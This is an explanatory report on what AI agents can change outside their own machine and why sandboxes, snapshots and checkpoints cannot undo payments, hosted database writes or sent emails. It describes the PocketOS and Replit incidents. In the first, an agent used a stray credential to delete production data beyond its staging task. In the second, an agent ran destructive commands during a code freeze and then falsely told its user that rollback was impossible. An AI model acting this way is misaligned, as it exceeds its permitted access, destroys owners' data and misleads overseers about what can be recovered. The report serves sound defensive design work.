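# Blast radius of AI agents beyond the local filesystem: payments, database writes and emails that rollback cannot undo

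## What can an AI agent change outside its own machine?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) picks the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Some actions affect only the computer where the agent runs, such as editing a file or saving a note. Others affect systems that belong to somebody else, such as charging a card, changing a customer record on a hosting company's servers, or sending an email. Whoever runs the agent can restore an edited file from a backup, but restoring the agent's files does not refund the charge, revert the customer record or recall the email. Engineers call the damage an action could do if it went wrong its "blast radius", a term borrowed from explosives.

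Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, but uses this one: "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". A tool is a function that the model can call. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, divides tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which modify something and cause the problems this report covers.

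Suppose a shop lets an agent handle complaints, and a customer writes that part of a $100 order arrived broken. The agent refunds $40 through a payment service, marks the order as partly refunded in a hosted database (one that another company runs and the shop reaches over the network), emails the customer, and saves its notes on the case to a file on its own disk. All of these steps except saving the notes change something outside the agent's machine.

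### From the model's text to a payment ledger

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The shop's developers give it a list of tools, each with a name and a form for its inputs. A tool call is structured output in which the model names one of these tools and fills in the form. For the refund, the call would contain a tool name such as "create_refund", the identifier of the original charge and the amount, but no money moves when the model writes it. The call also has its own identifier, which, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, is used later to match the result to the call.

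The runtime, which some papers call the "harness", is the program around the model that executes its tool calls, stores progress and handles errors. It then reads the call and runs the code that the developers wrote for that tool. In the shop's case, this code sends a request over the network to the payment service's API (application programming interface), which is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, with rules for their form. The request includes a credential, a secret string often called a key or token, that shows the service on whose authority the request is made and what it is allowed to do. The credential need not be included in the model's input.

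*Create a refund*, a reference page from the large payment company Stripe, describes a request that takes a charge and, optionally, an amount in the currency's smallest unit. A $40 refund is therefore written as 4000. A model that writes 40 refunds forty cents, and one that omits the amount refunds the whole order. If enough of the charge remains, Stripe records the refund and returns an object with the refund's identifier, amount and status. The runtime passes this back to the model as text, and the model either makes another call or finishes.

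That reply is the agent's only evidence that anything happened. If the network drops it, the money has moved all the same.

### The credential sets the reach

The list of tools an agent has often doesn't show what it can damage. Stripe also offers agents a ready-made connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for supplying agents with tools. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a single tool, "stripe_api_write", that can create a refund, cancel a subscription or delete a coupon, among many other actions. The permissions on the credential determine which of these actions will work. Stripe tells developers to give an agent's key only the permissions it needs, and from December 2026 the connection will refuse full-access keys. Stripe also marks refunds through this connection as requiring a person's confirmation. The shop in the example calls the API from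 its own code, so it has no such prompt unless its developers build one.

An agent with a web browser and a person's login can do roughly what that person can do on the site. Stein attributes the recent growth in action tools largely to general-purpose tools like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, describes credentials as the agent's authority over external resources and criticizes most of the literature for treating them as mere configuration.

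In April 2026, an overly broad credential let a coding agent delete the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* relates the account published by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task, looked for another token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains. Unknown to him, it also gave access to the entire API of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, including the power to delete storage volumes. One call deleted both the production database and its backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent had been working in a staging environment,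 a copy of the system meant for testing, so its task did not involve production data.

### External state, side effects and blast radius

External state means data or facts outside the agent's own machine, for instance in a bank ledger, a hosted database or a recipient's inbox. *Always-On Agents* describes payments and messages as consequences that the agent does not fully own once it has committed them. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes to price agents' actions the way an insurer would, gives a longer list: ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, security permissions and production systems.

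In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) draw a similar line based on what can be rolled back. The runtime can always return the agent's context (everything it has read and written so far) to an earlier point by cutting off the later text. The outside world can be only partly restored, and how far depends on the action. They argue that a better planner or a more capable model does not help, because the limit comes from what the agent has already done.

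A side effect is a change that a tool call makes to external state, such as marking an order as refunded. Looking up the order has no side effect. The actuarial paper uses a stricter test, under which an action counts only if it changes some external component, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change by itself. That test suits an insurer, who has little interest in a flag that the agent can flip back, but it is too narrow for anyone who also cares about reversible changes that nobody notices.

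The blast radius is everything that one faulty action or run could change or damage, given the access it has. Authors measure it in quite different ways. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) deals with agents that repair failing servers, and computes a score for each proposed action *a*:

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

The sum covers the services within three steps of the target in the dependency network. For each service *s*, w(s) is its share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action *a* degrades it. The total is the expected disruption. This measure works for a server restart, but a mistaken $40 refund to the wrong customer would score about zero because it doesn't degrade any service.

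*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a set instead of a score:

BR_max = R(S) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_consumed }

R(S) is the set of resources within the agent's permitted scope. The operator assigns each resource *r* a damage figure, blast(r), in advance. The agent has a damage budget, β_max, and has already used β_consumed of it. The resources that remain in the set are those the agent may still touch. This definition doesn't use probability, which brings it closer to the sense that matters for payments and emails. Operators want to know what a bad call could reach before anyone can estimate how likely that call is.

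Blast radius should be measured over a whole run as well as a single action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the maximum damage that a single action can cause, but also warns that actions that are safe one by one can be dangerous together. One mistaken $40 refund is a small loss, but an agent that misreads the refund policy and grants that refund for 500 complaints overnight gives away $20,000 without any single call looking odd.

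### Large is not the same as irreversible

The severity of an agent's mistake depends on whether it can be undone, as well as on its size. If an agent puts the wrong label on 50,000 database records, the blast radius is large, but one more command can restore the old labels if somebody kept them. Pasting one password into a message to a stranger exposes a single fact to a single person, yet it can't be reversed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, remarks that a leaked credential "cannot be unread". The owner can replace the password to stop further use of it, but can't take back anything the stranger has already copied.

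Somebody also has to notice reversible damage before it can be undone. If 50,000 wrong labels go unnoticed for a month, people will have made decisions based on them in the meantime. In 68% of the reports where the paper could establish the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The reports cover only cases where something did go wrong, mostly on local disks, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

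Sometimes nobody knows at the time whether the damage can be undone. More than 30 hours after the PocketOS deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from the past few months, but Financial Express reported that Crane later confirmed the data was back.

Tool labels don't distinguish reversible changes from irreversible ones very well. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools into four classes: pure (computes from its inputs alone), read, write (makes a change that can be corrected later) and destructive (makes a change that can't be undone). Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the MCP standard, also has a "destructive" label, but uses it as the opposite of "additive". Sending an email is destructive under the first scheme, but a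 developer following the wording of the second could label it harmless because it adds a message and deletes nothing. None of the standard's four behavioural labels indicates how many records a call would affect. The project also acknowledges that the labels are hints, and that a server's labels can be mistaken or deliberately false.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls that customers made through its API. Claude judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found some sign of a human in the loop for 73% of all the calls. The irreversible count is a rough guide because the data comes from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and nearly half the calls were software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to fix. Stein gives some reason to expect the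 irreversible share to grow. Among 177,436 publicly available agent tools, those that act on the world rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though a download doesn't prove that an agent ever called the tool.

### The second $40

Stripe lets a merchant refund a charge in several parts and returns an error only when a request exceeds the amount left. If the shop's agent refunds $40 of a $100 charge and then repeats the request by mistake, Stripe accepts both, and the customer receives $80. A third request would fail because only $20 remains. If the agent had refunded the full $100, Stripe would have rejected the repeat immediately. According to Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, its service also rejects duplicate full refunds automatically, but it checks for duplicate partial refunds only if the developer turns that check on.

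An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect on state whether one carries it out once or several times. Usage varies a little, and Zhai and colleagues keep the word for actions that change nothing at all, such as reading a file. In the wider sense the shop's four steps come out like this:

| Step | Where the result sits | If the step runs twice |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | Payment service, then the customer's bank | The customer receives $80 |
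| Mark the order "partly refunded" | Database host | Nothing further changes |
| Email the customer | The customer's inbox | Two emails arrive |
| Write notes | The agent's own disk | A duplicate note, which the shop can delete |

Marking the order is idempotent only because it sets a value. If the tool instead added $40 to a running total of refunds, the second run would make the total $40 too high.

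Suppose a shop's agent responds to a complaint by refunding $40, marking the refund in the database, emailing the customer and saving notes to its own files. One way this can go wrong is that the agent was mistaken, for example because the complaint concerned another order. Restoring the agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its files and progress, would remove the notes but would not reverse the refund, correct the database or recall the email, which the customer has already read.

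In the other case, the agent was right to issue the refund. The payment service recorded it, but the runtime crashed before saving the reply. When the runtime restarts, its saved progress shows a complaint with no refund, so it sends the $40 again. Taking back the first refund would not help, because the shop did owe the customer $40. The shop needs a way to find out that the first refund went through, or an idempotency key, which lets the payment service recognise the second request as a repeat.

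## Why do sandboxes and checkpoints leave external state exposed?

Operators can use sandboxes, snapshots, version control and checkpoints to contain or undo much of what an agent does on its own machine, but these tools act only on files or memory that the operator controls.

A filesystem sandbox limits which files a program may read or change. The shop could confine its agent to one folder, so it can write notes there but can't overwrite the accounts. A container is an isolated environment that holds a program and the files it needs, and a container snapshot is a copy of those files at one moment. Version control, usually done with Git, keeps a history of the file versions that someone has committed (deliberately recorded). An agent checkpoint saves the conversation and the agent's progress, and in some products the files too.

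Suppose the shop finds out that the complaint concerned another order and tries to put everything back:

| Mechanism | What it saves | What happens to the notes file |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem sandbox | Nothing; it only limits access | The shop can delete the agent's folder |
| Container snapshot | The container's own files | It returns to its old state, unless it was on storage attached from outside |
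| Version control | Committed versions of files | It returns to its old state, if somebody had committed it |
| Agent checkpoint | Conversation, progress, sometimes files | It returns to its old state, if the product tracks that file |

None of these mechanisms reverses the other three steps. Rolling back may even leave the shop worse informed, because it erases the notes, which were the shop's local record of a refund that really happened.

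A more complete snapshot doesn't help. A snapshot of a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, can include its memory, so a program can resume mid-task. If the shop took the snapshot just before the runtime sent the refund, the restored runtime will be about to send it again. Wingware's *Tutorial*, a guide to working safely with the coding agent Claude Code, recommends such snapshots before risky operations. It also advises developers to keep the agent away from customer data and server infrastructure, and to review its changes before sending them to a remote repository by hand. These restrictions make external systems safer by keeping the agent from reaching them, since the snapshots protect only the virtual machine.

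A filesystem sandbox can give some of that protection indirectly. For example, it could have hidden the stray token from the PocketOS agent. This is less useful for the shop, because its runtime needs a working payment credential to issue any refund.

### Cutting the network

Network isolation blocks or filters the connections a program can make. With no connection, the agent can't charge a card, write to a hosted database or send an email. That suits an agent that only edits local files, but three of the four steps in the refund example need the network. The model also usually runs on its provider's servers, so the runtime needs a connection to get the next tool call.

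The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of domains the agent may connect to. The shop would list the payment service, the database host and the email provider. If someone tricked the agent into uploading customer records to a website not on the list, the allowlist would block the upload. It would not block a $100 refund where the shop owed $40, or an email to the wrong customer, because both requests go to allowed domains.

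Most filters can't distinguish harmless requests from destructive ones. HTTPS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the contents of a request and usually leaves only the domain name readable. An operator can install a filter that decrypts the traffic, but the filter then has to parse each service's requests. The call that deleted the PocketOS data went to an address ending in "graphql/v2". GraphQL is a style of API in which harmless lookups and destructive commands typically share one address and differ only in the text inside the request.

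Railway applied no further checks of its own. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's statement on the incident, Abdelwahab describes how its API had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". In GraphQL, a mutation is a request that changes data. An allowlist that included Railway's API would therefore have let the deletion through. Once the allowlist permits a domain, what the agent can do there depends on the credential, so operators also narrow the credential itself.

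### The output commit problem

Computer scientists ran into this limit long before language models, while working out how networked computers could recover from a crash. In rollback recovery, each program regularly saves checkpoints to storage that survives a failure. After a crash, the programs return to saved states that are consistent with one another. If program A goes back to a point before it sent a message, program B must go back to a point before it received that message.

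This works as long as every recipient can return to an earlier state. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) uses the term "outside world" for recipients that can't. A printer can't undo a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't take back the money it has handed out. Before a system releases output to the outside world, it must make sure that it could recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails later. The survey traces the name for this, the "output commit problem", to Strom and Yemini's *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985).

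Strom and Yemini's system writes its logs to storage in the background while programs keep running, which is faster than stopping for every message. But it holds back output to the outside world until it has safely stored the log entries on which that output depends.

For the shop, the payment service is part of the outside world. If the runtime follows the rule, it saves everything that led to the $40 refund before it sends the request. After a crash, it recovers the decision to refund that amount for that order. The saved state may not show whether the request got through, but the runtime won't process the complaint from scratch and perhaps arrive at a different amount.

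The rule implies that once a system has released output, it must never return to a state from before that output, because doing so won't undo the effects outside the system. An agent's rewind button breaks this rule whenever the user picks a point before an external call. The theory also assumes that the output was right and only the machine failed, so it doesn't help a shop whose agent refunded the wrong order, even if the agent recorded the refund accurately.

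### Limits in the product documentation

Makers of agent software acknowledge these limits in their manuals. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program copies a file before editing it so the user can restore the earlier version. These checkpoints cover only file changes, and actions on databases, APIs and deployments "can't be checkpointed". For those actions, Anthropic directs users to permission settings, which control what the agent may do without asking.

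Checkpoints also miss some changes to local files. Anthropic says Claude Code tracks edits made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by terminal commands. It usually can't undo edits by subagents, which are helper agents that handle parts of a task. If the shop's agent ran on Claude Code and added its notes with a terminal command, a rewind would not remove them, even though the file is local. Claude Code also lets the user restore the conversation without the files, or the files without the conversation. If the user rewinds only the conversation, the agent loses its memory of the refund, but the notes file still records it.

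Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has a similar feature. *Rewind sessions for agents* gives the example of a user who has made requests A, B and C and returns to the state after A by naming B, which undoes both B and C. The system restores the session's data, but not data that the application keeps for a user or for all users. Google leaves it to the developer to restore any external system that a tool has changed.

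ADK keeps the rewound requests in its log, where a person can still look them up, but doesn't send them to the model. Google says the model "effectively forgets" them. If the refund was part of request B, then after a rewind to A, the log and the payment service still have a record of the refund, but the model's input no longer includes request B. A running total of refunds in the data kept for that user would survive the rewind and still be correct. IQAI, which publishes a separate framework also called ADK, lists API calls, database writes and sent emails as things a rewind can't automatically undo.

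LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, treats an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. According to LangChain's *Persistence*, checkpoints save the graph's state so that an agent can continue a conversation or recover from a failure. Developers can also return to an old checkpoint, but LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that LangGraph then reuses the saved results of the nodes before the checkpoint and runs the later nodes again, including their API requests. If the shop returned to a checkpoint before the refund node, the replay could send another $40.

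A developer who knows that a refund went through can keep LangGraph from issuing it again when resuming from an old checkpoint. The developer creates a new branch from the checkpoint, edits the saved state and marks the refund node as having run, so the graph continues from the next step. This preserves the original history but doesn't reverse the refund. LangGraph can't verify that the refund went through, so somebody has to check with the payment service first.

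### PocketOS: one deleted volume, several accounts of the recovery

The fullest account of the PocketOS deletion is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, written before the outcome was settled. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a volume (a unit of hosted storage) in nine seconds, without any request for confirmation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

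When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This answer, which newspapers called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent made the call, because a model composes such an answer after the event from the text of the conversation.

Crane's company restored its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The agent had not touched these external records, and they were now the best evidence of what the database had contained.

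Restoring the old backup also put the company's database out of sync with Stripe. The database went back to its January state while Stripe's records still ran to April, much as the shop's restored notes would no longer match the payment ledger. Businesses that had signed up in those three months no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

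Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane relayed the news from Railway's chief executive. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) also reports that Crane confirmed the recovery that Monday. In Railway's own statement, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data".

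Techzine's report that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data is consistent with the situation over the weekend, when only the old backup was available. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* supports this timeline, reporting that Railway recovered the more recent data after Crane's first post. The evidence that the recovery was complete is mainly Railway's own statement. Crane's post confirms that the data was restored but doesn't mention whether anything was missing, and Tom's Hardware writes "apparently in full".

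Crane and Railway agree on the command, the stray token and the API's lack of any undo. Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the API erased them immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups and the API tokens. Crane claims, based on Railway's documentation, that the backups were lost with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion also affected the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Crane also claimed that every Railway token had full access to the API. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to end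 up with the broadest kind.

Railway may not be able to recover data after other kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had wiped a database with a command run inside it asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios". PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, and the company keeps a snapshot for such cases. The forum customer's volume still existed, but the data inside it was gone. An agent with a database password can cause this second kind of loss without calling the hosting company's API.

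### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was creating an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from a user's written instructions. According to TechTarget, the serious trouble began on 17 July, the eighth day of his project. Lemkin then posted what appeared to be screenshots of the agent admitting that it had deleted the production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

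Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's side. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that he had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on live business data. This was possible because development and production shared one database, which SaaStr admits it had not realised. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

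The agent had also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts dated 18 July in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. These accounts may describe the same event in different words. Replit attributed the agent's false claim to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented things as fact.

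The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* describes the incident as mostly a social media storm and quotes Masad on a one-click restore for a project's entire state. That is fair regarding the lost data, but a user who believed the agent's claim that the data was gone might have given up on data that could still be restored. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it called deleting a volume the most irreversible action possible, three days before Railway recovered the data. The company that holds the data is a better source than the agent on whether a loss is permanent.

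Replit's checkpoints can cover a database as well as code. According to Neon, a database company, Replit's history feature pairs each code checkpoint with a database branch, a version that starts from the data as it stood at that moment and doesn't require a full copy. Replit can then restore the code, the data and the agent's memory from the same point. It can do this because it controls versions of both the code and the database, but it has no such control over a bank's records or a customer's inbox.

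After the incident, Replit began separating development databases from production ones. This keeps an agent's experiments away from live data, but it also means that checkpoints don't cover that data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a checkpoint rollback "never touches your production database". Users have to restore the production database with a separate feature, which returns it to a chosen moment. Replit's manuals differ slightly on the development database. *Data recovery* describes it as part of every checkpoint rollback, whereas Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* says users must select it.

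Suppose a Replit agent gained access to a production database today and emptied it. A checkpoint rollback would restore the project's files and return the agent's memory to a point before the deletion. The production database would stay empty until somebody used the separate recovery feature, and the agent would have no record of emptying it.

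## Which payments, database writes and messages can be undone?

"Undo" can mean exact restoration or compensation. Exact restoration puts a system back into its earlier state, as though the action had never happened. Compensation adds a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund after a charge, and both stay on the record. An action is irreversible if it allows neither. Whether and how a payment, a database write or an email can be undone depends on the service that handles it, how much time has passed and who has seen the result.

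### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold to restore an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

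The shop can change the order's status from "partly refunded" back to "paid" if the runtime saved the old value, the agent's credential still allows writes to that record, and nobody outside the shop has used the new status. An audit log, which lists every change to a system, may show what the record used to contain, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore it. The shop can't undo the email to the customer, even if it kept a copy, because the email went to someone outside the shop.

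From these conditions Waghmare and Sufi build five reversibility classes:

| Class | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a bounded, knowable cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee |
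| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who has access to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the consequence | Sending a password to a stranger |

A call's worst effect determines its class, so a call that updates an order and also emails the customer is R4. Any unrecognised call is also R4. The classes apply only to tools that work as intended, so they don't cover a refund tool that sends the wrong amount because of a bug.

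Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. They don't raise an action's class for an incidental notification, such as the email Stripe can send a customer when a merchant issues a refund. The customer learns about the refund either way. Waghmare and Sufi concede that the line between the two cases needs clearer guidance.

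Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for, and those that are irreversible. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that fall into the first two classes. The shop's agent has four tools, and only those for the order status and the notes have an exact inverse, so its ratio is 0.5. They infer that at least half of the steps in a run cannot be exactly undone if the user changes the instructions. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally. If an agent looks up an order ten times and issues one refund, only one of its eleven steps cannot be exactly undone.

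Reversibility can also be graded, as in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026). A person writes down in advance which tools reverse which others, and with how much loss. Before each change, the program searches these notes for a sequence of steps that would undo it. A step with an exact inverse scores w, the note-writer's confidence on a scale up to 1. A step that allows only compensation scores w(1 − w_loss), where w_loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. Irreversible steps and any side effects on the outside world score 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, φ = min φ(u), and the program blocks any change that scores below 0.80. For example, with full confidence and a loss weight of 0.3, a cancellable booking scores 0.7, so the program blocks it.

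That strictness can lower an agent's task score. Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. It raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The largest loss was in retail, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The score measures how often the agent completed its task correctly, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

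### How many tools can an agent take back?

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They judged 333 to have no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as irreversible, 39 as hard to recover, 18 as compensable and 31 as restorable. Anthropic found that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible. The two results are compatible because Anthropic counted calls rather than tools, and an agent may call a harmless tool thousands of times for every email it sends.

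The ratings are drafts that the authors wrote with AI assistance and checked only weakly. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. He explained the first nine ratings himself and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for the other 139. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Agreement was lowest for the 31 sampled tools that the draft called restorable. Sufi kept that rating for one and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible. He kept the rating for 30 of the 34 tools that the draft called irreversible. The review was not independent, so it doesn't establish which labels are right, but it suggests that people should trust a restorable rating less than an irreversible one.

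Many tools already carry labels from their own developers. The Model Context Protocol defines four yes-or-no hints about a tool's behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning if true | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
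| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities | True |

A program that follows these defaults assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool. The project behind the standard reports that many servers provide no hints and that programs differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol, asked how a program could use a flag that it can't trust. In the end, the protocol left each program to decide how much weight to give the hints, based on what it knows about the server.

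Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and compared the results with their own ratings for 481 tools. Read-only tools became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. The two sets of labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. Most of the tools with matching labels only read data. Among the 178 tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated as changing something, the labels differed for 95, more than half.

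In 85 of the 118 cases the hints gave the more severe class, nearly always R4, because the open-world hint covers everything from a search of a partner's catalogue to a bank transfer. The hints classed ten other tools as having no effect, although the authors had rated them irreversible. Either the draft ratings or the developers' hints are wrong about those ten. This kind of disagreement is more dangerous, because a program that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run them without asking.

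The hints also cannot express compensation, so the comparison found a mismatch for all 13 compensable tools. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a post from a maker of MCP software, describes a proposal for a "reversibleHint" that would mark tools with reversible effects. The shop would still not know from a yes-or-no flag whether "undo" means restoring a record or paying a cancellation fee.

### Restoring a snapshot can erase later work

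Waghmare and Sufi tested whether recovery works when somebody else has made changes after the agent's. In one test, an agent edited one paragraph of a file, and another writer then edited a different one. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the file that they tried.

A more cautious method restored the snapshot only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. Otherwise, it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to fix, which protected the other writer's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the other writer's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

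Undo commands can reverse the wrong change. In one case, an agent made a Git commit and a contributor then added another. The command documented for undoing the agent's commit removes the latest commit from the branch, so it removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, but the project's history no longer included it.

An action can also be undone in one program but not in another. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. These tests were small, used made-up data and were chosen to probe particular weaknesses, and the writers always took turns. They show that such losses can happen, but not how often.

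### Payments get harder to undo at each stage

An online card payment usually begins with an authorisation, in which the merchant asks the customer's bank to set the money aside without sending it yet. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* gives the example of hotels, which often authorise the full price before a guest arrives and collect it when the guest leaves. If the merchant doesn't collect the money, the hold expires and the money becomes available to the customer again. For online payments that the customer initiates, the hold lasts seven days on Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. Visa allows only four days and 18 hours if the merchant initiates the payment.

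The shop can cancel the hold while it is still in place, which many payment companies call a void. Stripe doesn't charge for this. Cancelling nearly restores the original state, but the customer may already have seen the hold, and Stripe warns that card statements don't always distinguish a hold from a completed payment. The release can also take time. *Place a hold for a payment*, from the European payment company Mollie, explains that the customer's bank decides if and when to release the money, whatever the shop requests.

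According to Stripe, some payment methods don't support separate authorisation, including US bank debits through the ACH network and the Dutch payment method iDEAL. Afterpay, an instalment service, takes the customer's first instalment at authorisation and refunds it if the merchant never collects the rest.

The next step is capture, in which the shop collects the reserved money. Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent* lists the stages at which a merchant can still cancel a payment, and completion isn't one of them. A merchant who wants time to catch an agent's mistakes therefore has to separate capture from authorisation before any order comes in. The *Authorize and Capture Guide* from WooCommerce, a widely used online shop system, warns that the system's "capture later" setting doesn't apply to orders from shopping agents unless the merchant also turns on manual capture in Stripe's dashboard.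 Otherwise, the shop collects the money from those orders automatically.

After capture, the merchant can only compensate the customer with a refund. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes a refund as a request to the customer's bank. The customer sees the credit about five to ten business days later. Stripe doesn't return the processing fee for the original payment, so a full refund repays the customer but the merchant loses the fee. A refund issued soon after the charge may instead go through as a reversal, which removes the charge from the customer's statement.

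In the example, however, the refund itself is the mistake, and the shop wants its $40 back. Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only in its Dashboard, not through the API. The agent's code therefore can't cancel a card refund it has issued. Reversals, the kind of refund that restores the customer's statement most completely, can't be cancelled at all.

Once a mistaken refund has reached the customer, the shop has to ask for the money back, and the customer may return it, refuse or never answer. This makes the refund hard to recover under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, even though a refund is the textbook example of compensation. Software that automatically refunds a charge when a task fails has no way to make a customer return a refund.

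Refunds are sometimes reversed without anyone requesting it. If the customer has closed the account, the bank may return the money, and Stripe allows up to 30 days for this. The shop's database would still list the order as partly refunded, even though the customer has received nothing.

In a chargeback, or dispute, a cardholder asks the bank that issued the card to take the money back, and the merchant can accept or contest the claim. This protects a customer whom an agent has overcharged, but not a merchant whose agent has refunded too much. Stripe warns that a customer who paid by bank debit may be credited twice if the merchant issues a refund while the bank is opening a dispute. A shop that lets an agent answer complaints therefore needs to check for open disputes before issuing a refund, since an unhappy customer may well have complained to the bank too.

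### Wires, instant payments and blockchains

Other payment systems make a transfer final almost at once. Fedwire is the US central bank's system for large transfers between banks, and the Federal Reserve describes its transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed". According to its *Fedwire Funds Transfer System*, a payment becomes final when the Reserve Bank credits the recipient's bank or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first.

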